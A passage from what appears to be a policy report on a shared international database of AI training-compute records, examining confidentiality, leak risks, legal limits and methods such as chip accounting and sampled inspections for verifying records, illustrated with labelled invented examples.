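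One option is to add up the reported figures automatically, show officials only the totals above a threshold, and require them to give a reason for seeing anything more. Critics could still fairly call this a general search, but it would cover few companies and only facts that the law already required them or their providers to report.

Members that break the rules risk suspension. According to the Egmont Group (2017), the heads of the units suspended Nigeria's unit after it repeatedly failed to address concerns about confidential information, including information from foreign partners. They also doubted its independence from the country's Economic and Financial Crimes Commission. Nigeria changed its laws and regained its rights a year later (Egmont Group, 2018). The group announced this at a meeting where members also suspended El Salvador's unit for lack of independence. The charter now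 lists 18 requirements for an independent unit, and existing members have until November 2028 to meet them.

Suspension seems to have worked on Nigeria, one of about 160 members. It would be a much weaker threat against the United States, because a compute database would lose most of its value without American records, and the other members would therefore hesitate to suspend an American agency for the same offence.

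### When domestic law overrides the promise

An agency may promise in good faith to protect foreign records, and its own country's intelligence service may then order it to hand them over. Heim and colleagues raise this problem for compute providers and give two examples. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese citizens and companies to assist the country's intelligence work if directed. In the United States, orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act required Microsoft to give the government access to between 42,000 and 43,996 accounts in 2022.

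Neither example shows a government taking records from a regulator that had promised to protect them. But an intelligence service can probably get information from another office of its own government at least as easily as from a private company, which has lawyers and must answer to its customers. A treaty could prohibit this, but under US law, for instance, a later act of Congress can override a treaty. The other members might never find out, because orders to hand over data to intelligence services are usually secret.

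Some of this exposure exists without a database, because laws such as the US CLOUD Act of 2018 already apply to data that American companies store abroad. Richardson and colleagues compared investment by American and Chinese operators, and found that only American companies had invested in 26 countries and only Chinese companies in eight. In those 26 countries, the US government could seek usage data directly from the operators. A database would add exposure for clusters like the one in Narvik. American intelligence agencies have no obvious legal claim on its Norwegian owner, but they could try to obtain the cluster's record from an American agency with access to the database.

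One technical reply is confidential computing, in which a chip processes a customer's code and data in a protected area that the provider can't read, so no government can force the provider to reveal them. Heim and colleagues see this as a way to make customers trust foreign providers, although some of the techniques are still unproven in commercial use. Confidential computing protects the contents of a training run but does little for a summary record, because somebody at the agency has to be able to read the record.

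The equivalent way to protect records is to share fewer of them. Heim and colleagues mention that providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, but in the split-run case neither provider has such grounds.

Their suggestion that providers report to the customer's home government would help more. An American provider that rented a cluster to the Toronto company would report to the Canadian government, and the US government would get only what Canada had agreed to exchange. If the providers in B and C both reported Larkfield to A, A could add up the two halves of the split run without a joint database. But other countries would then rely on the developer's home government to act on the reports and share them. If A has no interest in enforcing its rules, or quietly supports Larkfield, no other country will learn of the run. Heim and colleagues propose the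 arrangement for close allies, where that risk is probably smallest.

Reciprocity gives governments another reason not to misuse their partners' records, since they may lose access to those records if the partners discover the misuse.

Companies' promises of neutrality are not enough. In 2017 Microsoft proposed that large technology companies become a neutral "Digital Switzerland". Heim and colleagues point out that Microsoft helped to defend Ukrainian government networks after Russia's invasion in 2022. Few people in Europe would object to that, but a government on the other side of a future conflict would have reason to doubt similar promises.

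No rule can stop a determined government from reading what its own agency holds. A member should therefore assume that its partners' intelligence services will see any field it shares. That may be acceptable for data about a finished run on a commercial cluster, but probably not for a defence supplier's plans.

### What reviewers found in the SWIFT agreement

An agreement between the EU and the United States on payment data shows how closely one side can supervise the other's use of its records. SWIFT, a Belgian company, carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury ordered it to hand over messages stored in the United States, for use against terrorism. SWIFT kept copies of all its messages on servers in both Europe and the United States, so the orders covered European payments too. In January 2010 SWIFT split its storage into separate European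 and American zones, so the Treasury needed an agreement with the EU to keep getting European messages.

The European Parliament withheld its consent from the first version, and a revised agreement entered into force that August. The change of location had given the EU bargaining power, which is an argument for keeping compute records in national registers.

The Treasury normally asks SWIFT once a month for certain types of message from certain regions. Europol, which does not see the data, checks that the request is as narrow as possible. A Treasury analyst can search the messages only after entering information that links the subject to terrorism. Overseers from SWIFT, and one from the European Commission, can question or block any search.

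According to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), the overseers checked all 29,807 searches made between December 2018 and November 2021, each within one working day. They questioned 697 and blocked 114 as too broad.

That is a block rate of 0.4 per cent, which could mean that the analysts were careful or that the overseers were lenient. The European reviewers had access to the logs of every search and examined 20 searches in detail, without finding a breach. But if one search in a hundred had been improper, a random sample of 20 would have included no improper searches about 82 per cent of the time. The reviewers also couldn't see some of the information in their sample because it was classified.

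Both sides have a reason to continue the programme. European authorities asked for 508 searches in the same period, and Europe received almost half of the leads from all searches, including those the Treasury ran for its own purposes. The Treasury supplied the leads on paper for security reasons, and European investigators complained that they took longer to process as a result.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2022) was favourable overall, with reservations. The Commission wanted the Treasury to explain better why it needed data from particular regions and of particular message types. It also asked for written procedures on how long to keep messages that analysts had extracted. The Treasury may keep these messages for as long as it needs them for an investigation, but it must delete all other data within five years.

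Compute records would have the same weak point, because an agency could delete the Narvik entry on schedule and still have a printout in a case file. But checking every search should be easier than at the Treasury, because a database covering a few hundred developers would be searched far less often.

### Personal data and trade secrets

Data-protection law covers any information in a record about living people, such as the name of a developer's ultimate owner. Trade-secret law covers information that is valuable because it is secret, such as a company's reservation of a large cluster for the spring.

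The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also applies in Norway. It lets an agency send personal data to a country outside the European Economic Area if the European Commission has found that country's protection adequate, or if the agencies have agreed suitable safeguards. The Commission's finding for Canada covers only commercial organisations. A Norwegian agency sending an owner's name to the Canadian agency would therefore need an agreement on such safeguards or an exception in the regulation.

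Heim and colleagues recount that the Court of Justice of the EU struck down two successive arrangements for transferring data to the United States, Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, for failing to protect Europeans' privacy. The Commission approved a third, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025, and the challenger, the French politician Philippe Latombe, appealed to the Court of Justice. The outcome matters less here because the framework covers American companies that sign up to it, not government agencies. The members would need a separate agreement, as they did for SWIFT data.

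Using company numbers instead of people's names in the shared record could reduce the problem. An official who suspected a shell company would then ask for its owner's name as part of a specific case. The database would miss some split runs, since it couldn't automatically connect two companies with the same owner.

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act protects trade secrets by requiring the Commission and national authorities to keep what they learn under the Act confidential and to request only data they strictly need. It also allows them to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. Existing EU law could therefore let them share information through a joint database, but only information collected under the Act. Collecting a list of clusters from compute providers would probably need a new legal basis.

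In the United States, federal officials commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without legal authority. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. If the American agency shared a company's filing with foreign partners without announcing beforehand that it would, the company could seek compensation. A law that allowed such sharing from the start would greatly weaken the claim.

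### American limits on compelled reporting

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches, also limits how the government may collect the records. Two Supreme Court cases on business records suggest what it might allow. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the court upheld a law that made banks keep records and report certain transactions. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hoteliers had no chance to contest the demand in front of a neutral decision-maker.

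A compute provider that files a fixed form for every run above a threshold resembles the bank, but it would resemble the hotel if officials could browse its customer list whenever they liked. This comparison favours short forms with clear thresholds, although no court has ruled on such a scheme for AI.

Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, expect companies to resist even limited collection. They cite the FBI's demand in 2016 that Apple give it access to a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple challenged the demand, but the FBI hired someone to break into the phone before a court could decide. The case is only loosely comparable, because the contents of a phone are far more private than the size of a training run. Bernabei and colleagues also have in mind more intrusive monitoring, by devices on the chips that might take snapshots of the model.

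The lack of a suitable statute is a more immediate obstacle. Heim and colleagues explain that emergency economic powers let the president control transactions with foreigners, but only during a declared national emergency. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information for industry assessments, but does not set up continuous reporting. Congress would probably have to pass a law to require regular reports on domestic customers.

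### Notice, correction and appeal

A company can't challenge a record it doesn't know about. The compute proposals contain little about how companies could learn of records about them or challenge those records. Heim and colleagues mention appeals and corrective action only for government orders to halt training or deployment. The rules below are therefore illustrative.

When a provider filed a record, it would send the developer a copy. Suppose the provider assumed that the chips ran at peak speed and reported 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, when the true figure was 6 × 10²⁵. The developer would have 14 days to object and supply its own measurements. If the two still disagreed, the record would show both figures until the national agency decided. Every foreign agency that had opened the record would receive the correction, so the query log would have to be complete.

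Notifying a company of a search is more difficult, because the notice could warn a company that was hiding a run. The agency could delay notice until the case closes, but for no more than a year unless a judge allows longer. The simplest way to divide appeals is to hear each one in the country whose agency made the decision. The Toronto company would challenge the contents of the Narvik record in Norway, whose agency holds the evidence, and any fine in Canada, whose agency imposed it.

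Rights like these can go unused. The European Commission's conclusions on the SWIFT agreement found that the procedures for handling people's requests appeared to work well. But the Commission urged the Treasury to make access and redress easier, and to consider how to test the procedures when no requests arrive. Bank customers rarely have reason to think an American analyst has looked at their payments. Large AI developers would know they are in the database and could afford lawyers, so they would probably use their rights more often.

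### Publishing totals

Even if the database were closed, its operators could publish figures on its use, as the SWIFT reviews do. Parliaments and companies could then judge whether the agencies used the data only for permitted purposes, based on the number of searches, refusals, onward transfers and breaches found by auditors.

Totals for computing capacity, such as those in the annual report that Behrens and colleagues propose, need more care. If Norway had only one large cluster, its national total would reveal that cluster's size. If it had two with different owners, each owner could subtract its own figure from the total to learn its competitor's. Statistical offices often withhold a figure to which fewer than three companies contribute, and the database's operators could do the same or publish only regional totals. A jump in the total just after a company opens a new site can also indicate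 the size of the new cluster.

The US Treasury refused to publish detailed figures on the volume of SWIFT data because terrorists could infer which types of message to avoid in which regions. A developer that wanted to hide a training run could likewise use a detailed table to find countries whose providers report almost nothing. The members could publish worldwide totals after a one-year delay and keep the country figures to themselves. They could still release search statistics every quarter.

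## What a leak would reveal, and how to limit the damage

If a thief copied the whole joint database, a competitor would value the dates and sizes of the training runs. A hostile army would value the addresses and capacities of the clusters, and a hacker would value knowing which cluster each developer uses.

Nobody has measured the damage a leak from the database would do. The estimates here are based on the invented Narvik records, events in the Gulf in 2026, and breaches at public bodies that hold comparable secrets.

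### What a competitor would learn

The Narvik records give the size and dates of the Toronto company's run and the cluster's peak speed. From these, a competitor could work out that the chips reached about 40 per cent of their peak, which indicates how efficiently the company's engineers use them. The competitor could also estimate that the run's 288 million chip-hours cost about $580 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour.

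The launch date is harder to infer. If a developer usually needs three to six months to test and prepare a finished model, a competitor that sees training end on 14 May should expect the launch between mid-August and mid-November. If the competitor had stolen the notice of the planned run back in January, it would have had seven to ten months before the launch to bring forward its own product, or to reserve chips that the Toronto company would need to serve customers.

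The record leaves out the number of parameters, but an outsider can estimate it by running the architecture method backwards with an assumed ratio of training tokens to parameters. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, and Meta used about 39 for Llama 3.1 405B. The first ratio implies about 1.8 trillion parameters and the second about 1.3 trillion. If the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the estimate covers only those.

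An entry marked "abandoned" could harm a company more than any of this, since investors would learn that half a billion dollars had produced nothing. But most commercial secrets in the database would lose their value within a year, once the model is on sale or has been overtaken.

### Five developers without their names

A thief might still be able to tell which developer each entry belongs to if the names were removed. The table shows five invented entries without names, next to public information a thief could find in an afternoon. The thief knows which five companies can afford runs of this size and, for simplicity, that each has one entry.

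| Entry without a name | Public information | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, February to May 2026, 4.1 × 10²⁶ operations | The Toronto company announced a contract with a Norwegian provider | Toronto company |
| France, January to March 2026, 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Elsinga released a model in June and published its training compute | Elsinga |
| Japan, March to June 2026, 2.2 × 10²⁶ | Pargeter accepted a subsidy that obliges it to train in Japan | Pargeter |
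| United States, November 2025 to March 2026, 1.1 × 10²⁷ | Corvane told investors that its training had ended in March | Corvane |
| United States, since April 2026, 2.5 × 10²⁷ planned | None | Dunmore |

There are 120 ways to match five names with five entries. The first public fact reduces them to 24, the second to 6, the third to 2 and the fourth to 1. The thief can therefore use the other four's disclosures to identify Dunmore's entry, even though Dunmore has disclosed nothing. That entry is also the most valuable, because its run is the largest and is still under way.

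In practice a company may have several runs or none, so the last match would be a good guess rather than a certainty. A lower reporting threshold would add mostly small runs, so the largest would still stand out. Replacing each name with a permanent code would be little better, because anyone who identified the company behind one run would also know which company was behind every other run under that code.

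To hide the developers properly, the database would also have to drop the country and the months, and give sizes only to the nearest factor of ten. The first three entries would then look alike, and so would the last two. But an official in Canada would learn no more from them than the thief, and wouldn't know which government to call.

### Addresses as a target list

Data centres became military targets in 2026. On 1 March, a day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, drones directly struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to the AWS status page, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026). More than six months later, a site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI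 Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Some customers lost data permanently, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

These were ordinary cloud data centres, and at first it was unclear whether Iran had aimed at them. Iran's intentions were clearer in April, when its armed forces published a video threatening Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt AI cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi. The video zooms in on apparently empty desert on Google Maps, then shows a supposed layout of the site, according to Republic World's *Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google*. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter confirmed the location, which was not publicly known.

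Iran has since renewed the threat against American-built data centres in the region. Stephen N R doubts in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* that Iran could do as much damage as it claims, partly because most of the American AI industry is elsewhere.

The Stargate case weakens the argument that a leaked register would show enemies where to attack. Iran found the site without one, and a building project of that size is hard to hide from a state with spies or satellite images. But The Straits Times reports that Emirati officials will probably respond by spreading the rest of the campus over several locations, and that they are considering building some of it underground. A leaked list of every address would undo much of the benefit.

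The capacity field would also let an attacker rank the sites. At the 1.3 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, the 120,000 chips in Narvik would draw about 156 megawatts. The Hindustan Times article gives an estimate of at least $50 billion per gigawatt for AI data centres, which would make the Narvik cluster worth about $8 billion. This information stays useful for as long as the building stands, unlike a launch date.

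### A map for hackers

During a long run, a developer regularly saves copies of the partly trained model, usually on storage close to the chips. A thief who knew which cluster was being used and the dates of the run would know where to look for these copies and when the model was nearly finished. The risk could be greatest when a careful developer rents from a less careful provider.

Blackmailers could also use the dates, because the pressure to pay would be greatest just before a deadline. At $2 per chip-hour, each day the Narvik cluster stood idle would waste about $5.8 million in rent.

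The records contain no passwords, network addresses or descriptions of defences, so a hacker who obtained them would still have to carry out the entire break-in. Many leading developers already name their main cloud partners publicly, so a leak would add danger mainly for arrangements that have not been announced.

### What is already public

Some of the database's contents would surprise nobody. This table compares what an outsider can often find with what a leak would add.

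| Subject | Often public | Added by a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Large commercial sites | Address, owner, rough power supply | Exact capacity, and sites that outsiders have missed |
| Who rents from whom | Announced partnerships | Unannounced contracts and their dates |
| Finished runs | Figures that developers publish or outsiders estimate | Runs behind models that nobody has released |
| Current and planned runs | Rumours and remarks to investors | Start dates and planned sizes |
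| Companies that are not training | Almost nothing | Evidence that a rival has no large run under way |

The last row follows from the database's completeness. Public datasets have so many gaps that a missing entry means little. If the database were complete, an agency could trust an empty search result, but so could anyone who obtained the leaked data. A competitor could infer from a missing entry that it had time to spare, or a government could infer that a foreign company had fallen behind.

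For similar reasons, a leak does more damage when the information is recent. If a run ended in May, someone who reads about it in a stolen record in December can often get the same information from the developer's own announcement. A thief who saw the record in March, before the run ended, would have had information that was not yet public.

### Bulgaria's tax agency

The best-documented precedent is the Common Reporting Standard for tax, developed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Under the standard, banks report the accounts of foreign residents to their own government, which sends the data each year to the countries where the account holders live. The Global Forum on Tax Transparency, a body associated with the OECD, monitors the exchange.

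On 15 July 2019 the media received a large amount of data that hackers had taken from Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency. The OECD's *Statement on the data breach in the National Revenue Agency of Bulgaria* (2019) confirmed that the stolen data included data from other countries. According to Tax Notes, it was the first breach of data exchanged under the standard. The hackers had reached only about 3 per cent of the agency's databases, but Bloomberg Tax's *Tax data exchanges with Bulgaria remain halted after breach* reports that the breach affected about 4 million living people and 1.1 million dead people.

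The Global Forum suspended other countries' obligation to send data to Bulgaria and sent a team of security experts. Switzerland withheld its account data for 2018 until the Forum approved the repairs, according to International Adviser's *Switzerland stops information exchange with Bulgaria*. In August, Bulgaria's data-protection authority fined the tax agency €2.6 million, according to GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *National Revenue Agency*. Losing the foreign data was probably the heavier penalty, because the fine moved money from one part of the Bulgarian state to another.

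The suspension applied only to data sent to Bulgaria. The OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2024 Update* (2024) shows that Bulgaria sent data to 65 partners in 2019 and 71 in 2020. According to Diacron Group's *Interim measures for non-reciprocal status for automatic exchange of CbC reports* (2020), Bulgaria would also temporarily send but not receive reports on multinational companies, which are exchanged separately. A 2022 OECD review mentions no complaints from partners about how Bulgaria received account data, so they had presumably started sending it again.

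States must pass a review of their confidentiality rules and security before they receive any account data, and further reviews afterwards. Reviewers can require a state to fix problems before it receives data. According to the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group citing Swiss information, Cyprus and Romania were for a time among the countries that sent data but received none because they had not met the requirements. But Bulgaria was already receiving data when it was hacked, so it must have passed the first review. The OECD acknowledges that no process can rule out a breach.

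The hackers attacked one of the places where the data ended up, so they did not need to attack the shared system that carries data between countries. A joint database would have the same weakness if its members kept copies. If each of eight members independently had a 2 per cent chance of a serious breach every year, the chance of at least one breach would be 15 per cent in a year and 80 per cent over ten years. If every member held every record, the first breach would expose all the records.

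### The chemical-weapons and nuclear agencies

International agencies attract more determined thieves. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, with equipment in a hired car for breaking into its wireless network. The OPCW was then working on the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England. The Netherlands expelled the four men and in October made the case public. Russia denied the accusation.

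The OPCW divides confidential information into three levels, "restricted", "protected" and "highly protected", by how much harm disclosure could do. Staff see only what their work requires. The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires the organisation to store information, as far as verification allows, in a form that does not directly identify the facility. The Dutch stopped the attack from outside the organisation, so the case is little evidence of how well these internal rules work, but it does suggest that a state under investigation may send people to the investigator's premises.

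In a compute database, the level could depend on the field and change over time. The name of a cluster's owner might be "restricted", a finished run "protected" and a planned run "highly protected". An official could then work with most records on an ordinary secure computer and go to a guarded room for the rest. This scheme is an illustration, not part of any published compute proposal.

Intruders have broken into computers at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo published contact details of more than a hundred experts who had worked with the agency. The IAEA said the data came from an old server it had already shut down. In October 2013 it disclosed that malware had infected some of its computers, but said that data on its network was unaffected. Neither incident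 is known to have exposed the confidential records that states give its inspectors.

A hacker could use leaked contact details to choose whom to trick, so a compute record could list a company's legal office instead of the engineer who filled in the form. The database's managers would also need to wipe old machines and test copies, which people tend to guard less carefully than the live system.

### Rounding and delaying the records

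The simplest protection is to collect less. McKernon and colleagues recommend that a registry of AI models should collect only the information its purposes require, and the same rule would suit compute records. Rounding the remaining figures also helps, and it loses little useful information if the bands are narrow enough. The table compares three ways of recording run sizes. The middle column uses Larkfield's two half-runs of 6 × 10²⁵ operations each. The last column shows what a thief could infer about the cost of the Narvik run at $2 per chip-hour.

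| Recorded size | What an official learns about Larkfield's total | What a thief learns about the Narvik run |
|---|---|---|
| Exact figure | 1.2 × 10²⁶, above the threshold | Cost of about $580 million |
| Bands that double (5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, and so on) | Between 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁶, so not below the threshold | Cost between $560 million and $1.1 billion |
| Bands of a factor of ten (10²⁵ to 10²⁶, and so on) | Between 2 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶, so uncertain | Cost between $140 million and $1.4 billion |

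Reporting figures in bands, with each band's upper limit twice its lower limit, would preserve this detection while hiding at least some commercial detail. Bands work less well for a run split into many parts, because each part adds uncertainty. The national agency could keep the exact figures and release them once an official had shown a reason to ask. The members would have to fix the limits in advance, and some developers would probably plan their runs to finish just below a limit.

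A delay protects launch dates better but weakens oversight more. Suppose Larkfield finishes the second half of its run in April and releases the model in August. With immediate entry, the agency in its home country has four months before the release to ask about safety tests. With a six-month delay, the two records reach the agency in October, two months after the release. The delay doesn't protect addresses, since the cluster will still be in the same place in October.

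If members delayed sharing records only for planned and running jobs, and shared those for finished jobs within days, agencies could still act before many releases. A government could deposit a sealed code for each record at the start, as in the proposals for nuclear declarations, so that it can't alter the record before sharing it.

### Keeping addresses somewhere else

Most searches do not require a street address. To follow up the Narvik run, the Canadian official needs to know the company's name, the size of the run and that the cluster is in Norway. Norway could keep the address in a separate file and put a cluster number in the shared record instead. Heim and colleagues likewise focus on the legal entities that own and operate data centres rather than on the buildings.

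If only the host country holds the addresses of its sites, other countries' agencies will struggle to check whether the list is complete. An analyst who sees an unfamiliar data centre in a satellite image can't tell whether it has an entry without asking the host, and if the host is hiding the site, asking would reveal that it has been spotted. Members could let a small international team visit the host country's offices to compare images with the addresses kept there, which would be slower but would leave no second copy to steal.

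Separate storage protects buried, dispersed or otherwise unknown sites much better than well-known ones. Someone who knows a commercial data centre's operator and capacity can often find it online. In a small country, even "one cluster in Norway" may be enough to identify the building.

### Isolated systems and security reviews

The database could run on a network with no connection to the internet, which officials would consult from a few guarded terminals. Hackers would then need an insider or physical access. Automatic checks, such as a nightly search for split runs, could continue inside the network. But officials would have to travel to a terminal for ordinary searches, so these would take longer and officials would make fewer of them, especially on a weak suspicion. Officials would also want printouts, which isolating the network would not protect.

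Isolating the database in a single building also risks losing it, as happened to customers whose data vanished in the Gulf. A second copy in another member state would survive a fire or drone strike at the first site, but it would also give thieves another target. According to the Hindustan Times article, the Emirates, normally strict about keeping data in the country, let some organisations move theirs abroad after the strikes. It's better to choose the second location before an emergency.

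Minimum security standards for members would follow the tax precedent closely. Reviewers would inspect an agency's systems before giving it access and return every few years. A country that failed the review could still send records but not receive them, so its partners would still see training on its territory, while its own agency would no longer see what its companies were doing elsewhere. If A had failed, it could not discover Larkfield's split run, although B or C might notice it and decide to tell A.

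This is a much smaller loss than excluding the country altogether, but the country must give information and get none back. Romania and Cyprus had strong reasons to accept because, as EU members, they were legally required to exchange tax data. A country with large clusters and no such duty might refuse to send anything until it could search the database too.

### Suspension after a breach

A careless member that is suspended should also stop receiving data but keep supplying it. That would limit the loss in detection, as it did with Bulgaria, but it would protect only records that the member had not yet received. Partners can't recall a stolen file, but they can reduce what there is to steal by letting members consult records without keeping copies. A break-in at one agency would then yield a few case files instead of the whole database.

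The threat of suspension may also discourage members from reporting breaches. Bulgaria could hardly hide its breach, because the media had the data, but an agency that found an intruder by itself might prefer to repair the damage quietly and keep its access. The rules could make late reporting a more serious offence than the breach, and let a member that reports within, say, three days regain access as soon as reviewers have checked the repairs. Partners would also need the report quickly to warn the companies whose plans and locations were no longer secret.

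## Whether the records could be trusted

The examples so far have assumed that companies file honest and complete records, but they might not. Suppose the owner of the Narvik cluster declared 60,000 chips instead of 120,000. An official who doubted the figure would have a company name and a location, and could ask for invoices or send an inspector. If the owner had declared nothing, the database would give the official no reason to look at Narvik.

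A missing record is much harder to find than a false one. An agency can look for false records by working through a list of known length, but to look for missing ones it has to search every place where a cluster might be. Even then, failing to find an unrecorded cluster doesn't prove that there are none.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides the task similarly. A verifier has to check that declared clusters were used as declared and within the rules, that they did no undeclared work, and that no undeclared clusters exist. The system is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a state that wants to cheat will pick the violation that others are least likely to notice. If inspectors discovered 95 per cent of false records but only 20 per cent of hidden clusters, such a state would hide a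 cluster rather than falsify its records.

The table shows what the main checks could reveal. The last column is a rough judgement based on the studies discussed below.

| Check | Can it reveal a false record? | Can it reveal a missing record? | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's report against developer's | Yes, unless they collude | Yes, if one of them reports | Yes |
| Chips sold against chips declared | Sometimes | Yes, for large clusters | Partly, since no common register exists |
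| Electricity use | Yes, for a cluster's size | Sometimes | Yes, for rough estimates |
| Satellite images | Rarely | Yes, for large and visible sites | Yes |
| Spot inspections | Yes | Only where inspectors can go | Yes, if the host agrees |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes | Yes | Yes, with uncertain results |
| Chips that attest to their own use | Yes | Only for chips with the feature | Not for large training runs |

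### Two reports of the same run

The easiest check is to compare the provider's record of a run with the developer's. The provider's invoice for the Narvik run implied between 2.1 × 10²⁶ and 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the Toronto company reported 9 × 10²⁵, just under the Canadian threshold, that figure would be far below the range and the agency could ask for measurements. A report of 2.5 × 10²⁶ would fit the range, so the comparison can't reveal a modest understatement. It can reveal a missing record if only one of the companies doesn't report, which is how the Canadian official found the Narvik run.

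The comparison fails if both companies lie, and it is impossible if one company is both provider and developer. An agency then needs figures from outside the company, such as those from the chip seller, the electricity supplier or the auditor who checks the company's spending on equipment.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec 2026) examines 24 of the tools used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's analysts compare what a state reports with what inspectors find and with other sources, such as news articles and tips from other states. One of the tools is a database that collects public documents on nuclear technology twice a day for analysts to review. Krawec considers an AI version highly feasible because researchers could build it without anyone's consent. For example, a planning notice for a large substation might point to a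 cluster missing from the joint database. Krawec considers mandatory hardware inventories much less feasible because no international body has the power to demand them.

### The chip account

Making and selling chips creates records before the chips reach a data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) prefers tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies take part in making advanced chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests a census of existing chips based on the makers' records. The IAEA similarly compares a facility's inventory of nuclear material with what should be there.

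For one country, the calculation is:

unexplained chips = chips delivered − chips retired − chips declared

This invented example counts all chips in H100 equivalents. "Delivered" includes chips made in the country, and "retired" includes chips that owners have exported again.

| Item | Chips |
|---|---|
| Delivered since 2023 | 500,000 |
| Retired | 40,000 |
| Declared in the database | 410,000 |
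| **Unexplained** | **50,000** |

If all 50,000 chips were in one cluster, they could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed, more than enough for an undeclared run above the American threshold. But they may also be in university clusters below the reporting threshold, or in storage until a building is ready. The sales records identify the first buyers, so the agency knows whom to ask. Baker and colleagues recommend responding to ambiguous findings in steps, starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation and, if necessary, a temporary pause of the clusters concerned or partial penalties.

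The account is not precise enough to rule out a hidden cluster. The smallest cluster worth listing, by the earlier calculation, has about 11,000 H100s, so an error of just over 2 per cent in the delivery figure could hide one. An owner could also claim to have scrapped chips that are still running. Aarne and Petrie propose sending faulty devices to a trusted facility for destruction, and members could require the same for retired chips.

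Chips smuggled out of one country add to its unexplained total, and they make the receiving country's total too low because nobody recorded the delivery. If a country received 500,000 chips, retired 40,000 and declared 480,000, its unexplained total would be minus 20,000. It would have declared more chips than the records could account for, which would suggest smuggling or an exaggerated declaration.

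A similar subtraction can be done for a single declared cluster. The Narvik cluster can supply about 1.05 billion chip-hours a year, of which the Toronto company's run used 288 million. If the provider can document another 600 million for other customers and maintenance, about 163 million are unaccounted for, enough for a second run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Scher and Thiergart propose that the data centre show it has too few unverified chip-hours left for a violation. They suggest checking the documented use by rerunning a sample of the jobs in a data centre that all sides trust. That would require the customers' code, which the database is supposed to work without.

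### Electricity and satellite images

If the owner of the Narvik cluster had declared only 60,000 chips, officials would expect it to draw at most 78 megawatts, and a meter reading of twice that would contradict the record. Officials could also use a grid operator's list of large connections to look for sites missing from the database, although the list would omit a data centre with its own power station.

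A power meter can't show what the chips compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that climate simulations and financial models can look much like AI training, and that no published study measures how often power monitoring would mistake one for the other. Programs that also use data on network traffic and chip activity have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but they haven't been systematically tested against disguised work.

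Satellites are more useful for finding undeclared clusters than for checking declared ones. They can photograph construction and cooling equipment, and infrared cameras can detect waste heat. But developers may learn to hide a run by spreading it over many ordinary-looking buildings. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at normal internet speeds. That is about a fortieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and it is unclear whether the method can scale to the largest models.

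### Inspections and the sampling formula

Inspectors can count the chips in a building and compare the total with the building's record. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately, with cameras to make sure that declared chips aren't removed. Inspectors can't tell from the chips who used them in the past, so they would also have to check the provider's invoices when they visit.

No agency could inspect every cluster and run, but a random sample can go a long way. If f is the share of false records and n the number of records checked, then

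chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the records are false, a randomly chosen record has a 95 per cent chance of being true. The chance that 59 randomly chosen records are all true is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5 per cent, so checking 59 records gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false one.

| Share of records that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
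|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The formula holds only if nobody can predict which records inspectors will choose and a check always exposes a false one. If inspectors recognised only half of the false records they looked at, 59 checks would give a 78 per cent chance of finding one, instead of 95 per cent. A bigger problem is that a cheat may need only one false record. If only one of 300 records were false, a sample of 59 would include it about 20 per cent of the time. Members should therefore inspect the largest clusters and any suspicious entries every year, and use random checks for the rest.

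None of this applies to undeclared clusters, because f describes only the records in the database. Inspectors draw their sample from those records, so they cannot select a cluster that has none. They could check all 300 records, find every one correct and still not know whether a 301st cluster had gone unreported.

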